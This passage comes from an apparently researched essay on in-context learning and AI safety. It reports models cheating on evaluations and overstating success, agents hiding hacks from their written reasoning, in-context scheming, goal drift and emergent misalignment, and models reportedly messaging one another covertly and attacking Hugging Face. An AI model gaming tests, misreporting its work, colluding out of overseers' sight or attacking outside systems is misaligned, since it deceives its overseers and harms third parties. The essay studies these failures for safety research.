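METR considers none of these figures a robust measure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable. Counting cheating attempts as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do those tasks honestly. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

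GPT-5.6 Sol now has a successor, but Rogero collects several similar cases from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Outside of tests, the analysis group Transluce found models overstating their success in real users' coding sessions.

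The studies in Rogero's overview differ on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models tests that no honest program can pass, found the same trend, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more elaborate, which case reports can support more easily than a change in frequency.

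### Did training or the context cause it?

Most of these cases show that a model cheated, but not why. *Honesty to Subterfuge* and the faulty-test experiment hold the weights fixed and show that feedback changes behaviour. A test of a finished model such as GPT-5.6 Sol does not separate the effects of training from those of context. Flawed rewards may have taught the model to cheat during training, but the instructions, failed attempts and test results in its context may also have led it to cheat.

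The March 2026 post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of the term. In one, reinforcement learning strengthens an unwanted behaviour because the reward function gives it a high score. In the other, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A commenter on the post quotes METR's 2025 view that cheating on METR's evaluations is evidence that a model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over, since the model receives no reward for its scores on those evaluations.

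That is a reasonable guess, but in-context reward hacking would also produce cheating during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions returned information that it could use in its next attempt, much as in the loop. METR itself believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often models cheat. In the 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80 percent with the original prompt. It fell to 70 percent when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer had intended. The wording had some effect, but the model tended to cheat under all three prompts.

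The cause of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face is even harder to determine. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another. OpenAI discovered this, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models were communicating through the system again, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. Training may have rewarded the earlier exploits, while messages from other agents may have supplied the method through the context. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) investigates the second possibility by studying how such strategies spread between coding agents. In its experiments, agents submitted code containing a hack while their written reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate,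 so reading the reasoning will not always reveal where a hack came from.

Separating the causes requires a comparison that varies the weights and the context independently:

| | Single attempts, no feedback | Repeated attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | rate A | rate B |
| After reinforcement learning | rate C | rate D |

The difference between A and C is the effect of training alone, and the difference between A and B is the effect of context alone. If D exceeds C by more than B exceeds A, training has made the model more responsive to feedback. A fair test would also need repeated attempts without feedback, to allow for luck. The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes part of this design, which is to compare reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek's R1 with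 V3. Even the earlier model's training text would have included material about cheating, so a high B would show that context can bring out a hack without reinforcement learning, but not that the model invented the hack on the spot.

Chen and colleagues come closest to the full comparison. They gave the same faulty tests to two small models before and after reinforcement learning for programming. The number of hacking errors rose from 61 to 196 in the Llama-based model and from 229 to 855 in Qwen3. This suggests that training made the models more likely to follow bad feedback in their context. But these are counts, not rates, and the increase may partly reflect that a model that programs better starts with more correct programs that a wrong test can spoil.

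They then repeated the training with faulty tests mixed into the examples, using a reward that depended mainly on the share of hidden tests a program passed. The errors fell to 119 in the Llama-based model and to 85 in Qwen3. Qwen3 also improved its programs over eight rounds of partly wrong feedback. But it did slightly worse on a separate set of recent problems with correct tests, probably because it had also become more reluctant to accept correct feedback.

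## Can a model take on a harmful goal from its prompt?

In the reward-hacking experiments, models found bad ways to pursue objectives people had set for them. A prompt can also change which objective a model pursues. The prompt may state a new goal outright, the model may infer one from examples, or its goal may shift as text accumulates during a long task. Researchers disagree about whether language models have goals in any deep sense, so "goal" here means only an outcome that a model's behaviour reliably works towards.

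### Goals stated outright

The most direct way to give a model a harmful goal through its prompt is to instruct it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the system prompt to tell four open models to behave maliciously, then gave them 2,000 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Another model rated each reply from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil), and the average score was about 50. This is not surprising, since developers train models to follow system prompts, but it provides a baseline for less direct methods.

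A user's message should carry less weight than the system prompt. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model to maximise profits, and the next message, from the user, told it to minimise carbon emissions instead. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently adopted the user's goal. Cutting emissions is a fairly harmless goal, but a malicious user could state a worse one in the same way.

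Even a legitimate goal can cause problems if the prompt emphasizes it strongly enough. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) cites 2024 work showing that models given a strong goal in their prompt can engage in "in-context scheming", pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding their abilities and aims.

### What Gopher learned from ten sums

Examples can convey a goal that nobody stated or intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed this with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt contained ten correct dialogues in which a computer helps a user evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each letter in turn, then gives the answer. Every expression in these dialogues had exactly two letters.

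They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three letters. It handled one and three letters as well as it handled two. With no letters, it produced a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6".

If n is the number of letters and q the number of questions, at least three rules fit the ten examples:

```
q = n            ask for each unknown value
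q = max(1, n)    the same, but always ask at least once
q = 2            always ask twice
```

All of the rules predict two questions when there are two letters. Gopher usually asked one question for one letter and three for three, which rules out "always ask twice". The remaining rules differ only when there are no letters, and Gopher still asked a question in that case.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though the examples or rewards it received were correct. Gopher's examples were correct, unlike the faulty scores and tests behind reward hacking, but they fit more than one goal. The prompt as a whole was less ambiguous because it began by explaining that the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the result once it has them all. The examples seem to have influenced Gopher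 more than that explanation did.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers Gopher's behaviour even if the model had no goal of "ask something before answering" and merely copied a layout in which a question always follows the expression. The definition requires only that the system is capable of the intended task, fails to do it, and behaves in a way that accomplishes some other task well. The system need not represent a goal internally or use one to guide a search, both of which the 2019 idea of a mesa-objective requires.

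The same paper describes reinforcement-learning agents whose wrong goals are stored in their weights. One learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. Another agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was in the middle, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end.

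The researchers fixed the CoinRun agent's error by training it with coins in more varied positions. Adding one example to Gopher's prompt, an expression without letters, would probably have corrected its error too. An error like Gopher's is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but hard to find in advance. The model follows the unwanted rule only while those particular examples are in its context, so developers who tested Gopher before anyone wrote the prompt would not have found it.

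### From narrow lessons to broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a harmful generalization when they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* treats it as one case of a general tendency for models to extend a behaviour from very narrow training data far beyond anything in that data.

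Emergent misalignment of this kind comes from fine-tuning, not from in-context learning, but the context can affect whether it appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. Without the references to fishing or the sea, the same questions produced no misaligned answers.

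In another experiment, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than one in 200 standard questions. The rate rose to 25 percent when they used a system prompt to request answers in a Python template resembling the training data. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after the insecure code, did not reliably remove the problem. The tendency was in the weights and the prompt triggered it, so the model would have appeared safe in an evaluation without the right cue.

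Prompts can also produce broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in the context can be enough. Li and colleagues, who cite that work, ran a blunter test of their own. They placed eight openly malicious answers before each new message and compared the effect with that of a malicious system prompt and of fine-tuning on insecure code, using the same four models:

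| Method | Average harmfulness (0 to 100) | Correlation with distance from the insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Malicious system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight malicious examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues measured how far each message lay from the insecure-code data in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. A value near −1 means messages closer to the code drew worse answers. Fine-tuned models showed this pattern strongly, but prompted models on average did not. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give a model the kind of general evil persona that a prompt can produce.

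That is good evidence about fine-tuning but weaker evidence about prompts. The eight examples contained no insecure code, so there was little reason to expect distance from the code to predict their effect. Distance from the examples would have been a fairer measure. The average for the malicious system prompt also combines very different results across models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. Because the examples were openly malicious, the test does not show whether models would have generalized from a narrow lesson.

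A prompt can make a model less aligned even if it contains no bad behaviour. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models harmless biographical facts about a notorious historical figure, written as questions and answers. The models began to answer as that figure, and their replies to unrelated questions became less aligned. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. (This is a different Kim from the one in the 2025 study on many-shot attacks.) Between 3 and 10 facts were enough for a model to adopt the figure's identity half the time. Models fully adopted the identities of harmless figures with almost no misalignment. When the figure was harmful, they expressed its characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80 percent of the time.

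Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect when placed in the prompt, although earlier researchers had produced odd generalizations by fine-tuning models on the same lists. Berczi and colleagues infer that a prompt can bring out only a coherent character that is already well represented in the model's training text. If they are right, a prompt mostly brings out a pattern of behaviour already in the weights, and fine-tuning can create patterns that a prompt cannot.

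Context can also restore some of a model's alignment. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of biographical facts, then added ordinary assistant answers to its context. These answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five. Prompts seem to have less effect on a persona the more firmly training has fixed it in the weights.

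### Goals that drift during a long task

A model's goal can change even when the system prompt stays the same and nobody supplies examples. An agent, a model that acts repeatedly through software tools, adds to its own context as it works. Arike and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated fund and told each to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, goals that required different investments. They then pressured the models to switch goals, for instance through news articles about rivals' success and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but no message directly told a model to change its goal.

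The researchers scored this goal drift as the fall, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Messages were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities that safety training is meant to instil.

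This drift almost disappeared under a more emphatic system prompt, which stated that the model had only one goal and should completely ignore the other consideration. But such emphasis resembles the strong goals that brought out scheming in 2024, so a developer who uses it to prevent drift may increase the risk of scheming.

Emphasis also helped less when an agent had to change course. In a second version of the task, the agent first had to pursue profit so that it could cut emissions later. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, including some where the first phase lasted 64 rounds. Across the models, failing to sell the old, polluting stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

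Arike and colleagues tried to find out why by altering the first phase. When they replaced it with filler of the same length, one token repeated, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless text. The more of these replies there were, the more the agent drifted.

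They attribute this to models increasingly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, as they copy examples in many-shot jailbreaking. They call the second test only suggestive, since most of its correlations were not statistically significant. The test also stretches the idea of a changed goal. A model that writes gibberish because its context is full of it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other objective.

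Newer models resist the pressure better, but they can continue drift that another model started. Menon and colleagues repeated the first version of the task with profit as the goal, and all the newer models they tested held to it through 30 rounds. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All of these models are now at least one generation old, but developers often pass a task from a cheap model to a more capable one, as in this test.

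Menon and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to drift had little to do with its tendency to obey the system prompt over the user. In the test that set profits directly against emissions, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than any other model not made by OpenAI, yet it easily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily accepted the user's goal in that test, but it switched goals at once when the researchers rewrote the system prompt mid-run. Training a model to rank its sources of instructions may therefore do little to stop it from continuing a record of bad behavior.

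Drift can also lead a model away from harm. In a second simulation, the system prompt ordered the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital emergency queue, while messages from the administration urged it to prioritize patients by the severity of their condition. An agent that drifted would arguably have behaved better than one that obeyed. The score measures only departure from the assigned goal, so a model that kept to a harmful goal would show no drift and still be unsafe.

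### Goal, character or instruction?

All these results describe behaviour, and at least three explanations fit them. The model may be following what it takes to be an instruction, playing a character, or pursuing a goal it has acquired. An agent that can spend money or delete files may do the same immediate damage in each case. But a clear order to stop should be enough to stop a model that is following instructions, and may not stop one that has a goal of its own.

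The character account has become influential. As Costa and Vicente (2026) summarise it in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a model learns to simulate many different characters because characters of all kinds produced the text it learns to predict. Later training then brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, a prompt can bring out a different character. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* likewise argues that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context.

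The experiments with biographical facts fit this account, since the degree of misalignment depended on which figure the facts described. They also fit the idea that the model was following an unspoken instruction. A reader who tried to replicate the work found that in some replies the model remarked that the questions seemed to sketch a person's profile. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen the same thing and that inducing a persona through context is "largely role-play". They added that fine-tuned personas seemed deeper in their early experiments.

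There is some evidence from inside the network, though it comes from research on fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified activation patterns associated with personas, including sarcastic, deceptive and manipulative ones. Adjusting individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

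*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning completely prevented broad misalignment. But the model's adherence to the narrow task it was being trained on also fell from 90 percent to zero, so it may have stayed aligned simply because it failed to learn from the training. The paper's more persuasive result is that adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned. Researchers could test whether this extends to prompts by suppressing the same patterns while malicious examples are in the context and checking whether the misbehaviour stops.

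Claims that a model has acquired a goal need a stricter standard than Shah and colleagues' definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes one in its concept of internally represented goals. A model has such a goal if it contains either an explicit model of what is rewarded or some less explicit representation that does the same job. Nobody can yet read these off reliably from the weights or activations of a large model, but the three accounts also lead to different expectations about behaviour:

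| Situation | Following an instruction | Playing a character | Pursuing an acquired goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted message says to stop | Stops | Usually drops the role | Continues, perhaps covertly |
| The usual method stops working | Reports the problem or tries what the instruction allows | Does what the character would do | Finds another way to the same outcome |
| Someone asks an unrelated question | Answers normally | Answers in character | Answers normally unless the goal is at stake |

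These expectations overlap, because a character can have goals and an instruction can tell a model to play a character. Still, they help interpret some of the drift results. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, other models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent a long phase investing in environmental stocks, and the system prompt now required a return to profit. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old environmental ones. A model that had acquired an environmental goal would have put the new money into environmental stocks too. Habit, or perhaps confusion about the instructions, explains this better. In a related test, GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer prompt but not when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

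The case closest to the first row of the table is ambiguous. After 15 rounds of profit-seeking, Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. They may have been attached to the old goal, or they may simply have imitated their earlier conduct, since no new message announced the change and the context was full of their own profit-seeking. A better test would announce the change clearly and block the old way of making a profit, so that a model could keep pursuing profit only by finding a new way.

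Asking a model what its goal is doesn't settle whether it has taken on a harmful one. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name a misaligned goal when asked at the end of a run. But a model can infer a goal from the record of its own trades, just as an outside reader could. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the versions that behaved badly, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

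The second group is hard to explain with a simple version of the character account, in which a model playing a villain should also describe itself as one, unless the villain is a liar. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, a model may misbehave without playing any one character consistently, and its descriptions of itself won't reliably predict what it does next.

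## Did reinforcement-learning systems learn in context before language models did?

By November 2016, three and a half years before GPT-3, some reinforcement-learning agents could learn a new task with their weights fixed. Two groups built them at about the same time, one at DeepMind and the other at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, using a technique called meta-reinforcement learning. The agents played slot machines and explored mazes without using language, but they fit the behavioural definition of in-context learning.

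### Learning in the activations

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze and has to start almost from scratch in the next. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train the agent on many different mazes, so its weights come to encode a general method for exploring mazes.

This requires a memory, which a recurrent network provides. Some of its activations, called the hidden state, pass from each step to the next. At step t the network computes:

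```
(action probabilities, h_t) = f(x_t, a_(t−1), r_(t−1), h_(t−1); θ)
```

Here x_t is what the agent observes, a_(t−1) is its previous action, r_(t−1) is the reward that followed, h is the hidden state and θ, as before, the weights. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a new task at random from a family of related tasks, and reset the hidden state.
2. Let the agent act for a set number of steps, giving it each action and reward as input to the next step.
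3. Adjust the weights slightly to make the choices that earned more reward more likely.
4. Repeat with many more tasks.
5. Freeze the weights and test the agent on new tasks.

During training, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network also receives the reward as an input. In the test, the agent still receives the reward but its weights no longer change, so whatever it learns about the new task must be held in its hidden state.

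Supervised learning had produced networks like this before. The curve-fitting network that Hochreiter and colleagues built in 2001 received, along with each new x, the correct y for the previous one. In 2016 Santoro and colleagues added a larger external memory. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) reports that the 2016 model achieved one-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, meaning it could recognise a new character after a single example. Both networks received the correct answer after each attempt. A reinforcement-learning agent receives only the reward for its own choice, so it also has to learn when to try something else.

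### Slot machines and unfamiliar pictures

The DeepMind paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), tested this mostly on bandits. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays out with a probability the player doesn't know. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between exploring (finding out which lever is better) and exploiting (pulling the one that looks better so far).

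They trained a small network, with 48 memory units, on 20,000 of these machines for 100 pulls each. Then they fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new machines. It lost less potential reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms that people had designed for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of machine. These results are for the best 5 of 100 training configurations, chosen on half of the test machines and measured on the other half, so a typical network may have done worse.

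When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance. The agent had therefore been using the rewards in its context rather than a fixed strategy that suited every machine.

The learned method could also exploit regularities that a general-purpose algorithm misses. In one experiment, the agent had five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. One lever paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount revealing which lever paid 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first and then the best lever four times, even though the eleventh paid only 0.55 on average and a random choice among the other ten would have averaged 1.4.

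A harder test came from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 had monkeys choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which hid food. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent turned its view towards one of two photographs it had never seen in training, and the same photograph brought a reward throughout the episode. The first choice could only be a guess, but from the second trial on, a successful agent always chose the rewarded photograph. Even with the best architecture and settings, only 43 percent of training runs produced such an agent.

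### Longer tasks and weaker results

Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI (2016) named their method *RL²* because a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a network to carry out a fast one. Their agent's hidden state lasted through several episodes of the same task, and training aimed to maximize the total reward over all of them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes exploration worthwhile without an explicit instruction to explore, since what the agent discovers early can earn rewards later.

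Duan and colleagues tried machines with up to 50 levers and 500 pulls. The table gives average total rewards for three of their nine settings:

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index (approximate) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

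RL² matched the standard algorithms on short problems but did worse than the best of them on the longest one. Similarly, in random worlds with ten states and five possible actions, it did better than every algorithm it was compared with over 10 episodes but worse than several of them over 100.

Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, to find out whether the network or the training had limited performance. The network then did as well as the index, so it could represent a better method than the one reinforcement learning had found.

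They also put an agent in mazes that it saw only through first-person images. In small mazes, its successful routes to the target averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, when it could use what it had already seen. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. The agent had trained on only two episodes per maze, and its routes got slightly longer in episodes three to five, at 43 to 44 steps.

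### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

Two years later, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to the brain. On the standard account, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex show activity that looks like a complete learning algorithm of its own. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal network, which then learns quickly through its activity alone.

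One of their simulations used a bandit task whose payout probabilities were steady in some periods and changed rapidly in others. People rely more on recent results when the probabilities are changing, and the network did the same with its weights fixed. The learning rates that fitted its choices were thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 used to train it. The comparison is loose, because the fitted rates describe how far an estimate moves after a result and the training rate describes how far the weights move, but it illustrates that the network had acquired a learning process unlike the one that trained it.

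In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a summary for general readers on DeepMind's website, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) state that the weights "were frozen" while the agent solved new tasks. This central fact was therefore public. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimization cites this line of work, and in 2020 forum users debated what the work meant.

### What does the hidden state contain?

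Suppose an agent has pulled the left lever of a two-armed bandit four times and won three times, and has never tried the right one. Assume also a uniform prior, which means that before the first pull every payout probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a lever pays on its next pull:

```
estimate = (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

left lever:    (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 4/6
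right lever:   (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 1/2
```

The added 1 and 2 come from the prior. They keep the estimate near one half while there is little evidence, which is why three wins in four pulls do not give an estimate of 3/4. The order of the results does not matter, so a player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses for each lever. A trained agent carries this information in its activations, which change after every pull while the weights stay the same.

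With one pull left, the agent should choose the left lever. With many pulls left, trying the right lever gives up an expected 1/6 of a reward on that pull, but there is a one-in-three chance that its true payout probability is above 4/6, in which case the agent can do better on every later pull. An agent that weighs this trade-off perfectly, given its prior, is called Bayes-optimal.

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training should push a network towards this behaviour although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Take all the training episodes in which a lever paid out on three of its first four pulls. The hidden payout probability differs from one episode to another, but on the next pull these levers pay in 4/6 of cases. A network that has to predict the result, and cannot see the hidden probability, makes the smallest average error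 (measured by the usual log loss) if it answers 4/6. The same holds for every other history. In general, the best prediction is

```
P(next | history) = Σ_k P(k | history) · P(next | k, history)
```

where k runs over the tasks that the agent might be facing. Each task's prediction counts in proportion to how probable the history has made that task. Training does this calculation in advance, so to speak, and leaves the network with a quick way to get the answer.

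Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a network of 20 memory units that predicted tosses of biased coins. When they plotted its hidden states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the one a programmer would draw to count heads and tails.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers also fitted a function that translated each network's hidden state into the Bayesian agent's record of the evidence. The Bayesian agent produced nearly the same outputs as the network when it worked from this translated record. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks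 also stored unnecessary information, such as the order of the results.

The behavioural evidence is stronger than the evidence from inside the networks. In the bandit tasks, the counts could be recovered fairly well even from the hidden states of untrained networks, perhaps because a large random network keeps some trace of all its inputs. Finding the counts in the activations therefore does not show that the agent uses them.

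These tasks lasted only 20 steps. In longer tasks, Wang and colleagues' agents fell short of the Gittins index at 100 pulls, and Duan and colleagues' agents fell well short of it at 500 pulls with 50 levers. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for Bayes-optimal behaviour: some setting of the weights must produce it, and training must reach that setting. Duan and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests that such a setting existed for their agents but training did not reach it. These agents can fairly be called approximately Bayesian on small problems, but not on larger ones.

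The theory also implies that an agent's conclusions depend on the tasks it was trained on, which act as its prior. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on machines where the two levers' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so that a poor left lever meant a good right one. These agents did very well on such machines, but on machines with unrelated levers they did worse than agents trained on that kind, presumably because they kept inferring one lever's payout probability from the other's.

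### How close are these agents to few-shot language models?

The two kinds of system differ in several ways that affect safety:

| | Meta-reinforcement-learning agents, 2016–2018 | Few-shot language models, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One narrow family per agent | Dozens of kinds of task in one model |
| Was adaptation trained for? | Yes, by changing the task every episode | Not deliberately; it came with next-token prediction |
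| Is reward in the input? | Yes, and bandit agents performed at chance without it | Usually not, though a prompt can contain scores |
| Who controls the context? | The researchers' simulator and the agent's own actions | Users, developers, tools, web pages and the model itself |
| Safety training to override? | None | None in GPT-3 as first tested; standard in later chat models |

Reinforcement-learning agents learned a much narrower range of tasks in context than language models did. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that recurrent agents had done almost as well as the best standard algorithms on simple problems, and leaves complex ones to future research. An agent that can only choose between levers can learn little that would raise safety concerns.

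The table oversimplifies the question of whether systems were trained to adapt. The researchers chose tasks that rewarded adaptation, but nobody wrote the learning method, which emerged from training. Ortega and colleagues also argued that meta-learning could arise "spontaneously" in a system that only predicts one long stream of data. If the system's memory is limited, it must keep returning to some earlier state, and each return in effect starts a new short task. They warned that developers could not easily control what such a system would learn to learn, and that this might lead to "undesirable emergent properties". They added that AI safety researchers considered this an open problem.

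Ortega and colleagues gave this warning in May 2019, a year before GPT-3, and it comes close to describing how in-context learning arose in language models. On the tests of foresight, it does well on mechanism but poorly on failure, since they named no particular harm and a reader could not have worked out from the warning what to test.

With no outsiders writing to the input and no safety training to override, these experiments had no counterpart to many-shot jailbreaking.

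The agents come closer to the other two concerns. They had everything that in-context reward hacking requires except a flawed reward. The agent in the photograph experiment also picked up a target from its context, since its weights did not specify which picture to pursue. But the researchers wanted this behaviour, and it served the reward they had trained the agent to maximise, so it is a much weaker case than a model that takes a harmful goal from a prompt.

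### Did any of these agents fail dangerously?

The phenomenon of in-context learning therefore had a precursor before few-shot language models. Anyone who thinks the alignment problem was new has to argue that the failures were new. The clearest evidence against that argument would be a case, published before GPT-3, of an agent with frozen weights that learned something harmful within an episode.

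Several published results come close to this. In 2016, the agents that wrongly assumed their levers were linked learned badly from their context. This was a failure of competence, because they were still trying to get the reward their designers intended, and the only consequence was a lower score.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) addressed the danger that an agent learning to reach new targets might enter forbidden zones while exploring. Grbic and Risi added a second network, an "instinct" that stayed fixed during the agent's lifetime and could restrain its risky actions. But the rest of the agent adapted by changing its weights rather than in context, and the paper appeared in May 2020, the same month as GPT-3.

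*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a clearer example. It measures both an agent's reward and its "cost", a penalty for unsafe behaviour. In one environment, a comparison method earned more reward as its record of past episodes grew, but its cost did not fall. In another, its cost rose while its reward declined. An agent can evidently get better at a task in context without getting safer, but the paper appeared five years after GPT-3.

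The closest match in kind may be the agent that Shah and colleagues described in 2022, which followed a bad partner to the wrong coloured spheres. It learned to follow during training, but it learned the particular wrong route from what it observed during the episode. This example also came after GPT-3.

In 2016, Wang and colleagues already had everything they needed to produce such a failure deliberately. They could have trained a bandit agent as usual, frozen its weights, and then tested it on a machine where one lever set the agent's reward input to 1 without paying out. Since that input was its only evidence about payouts, the agent would almost certainly have settled on that lever. This would have been a small case of in-context reward hacking.

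## When did safety research agendas begin to list in-context learning?

Research agendas list the problems their writers want others to work on, so they are a useful, if imperfect, record of what AI safety researchers had in mind before GPT-3. Four appeared between 2016 and 2018, the same years as the first reinforcement-learning agents that learned with frozen weights. They cover reward hacking, distributional shift and hostile inputs, but none mentions in-context learning, which had its own heading in a research agenda by 2024.

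### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine-learning system could cause an accident. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
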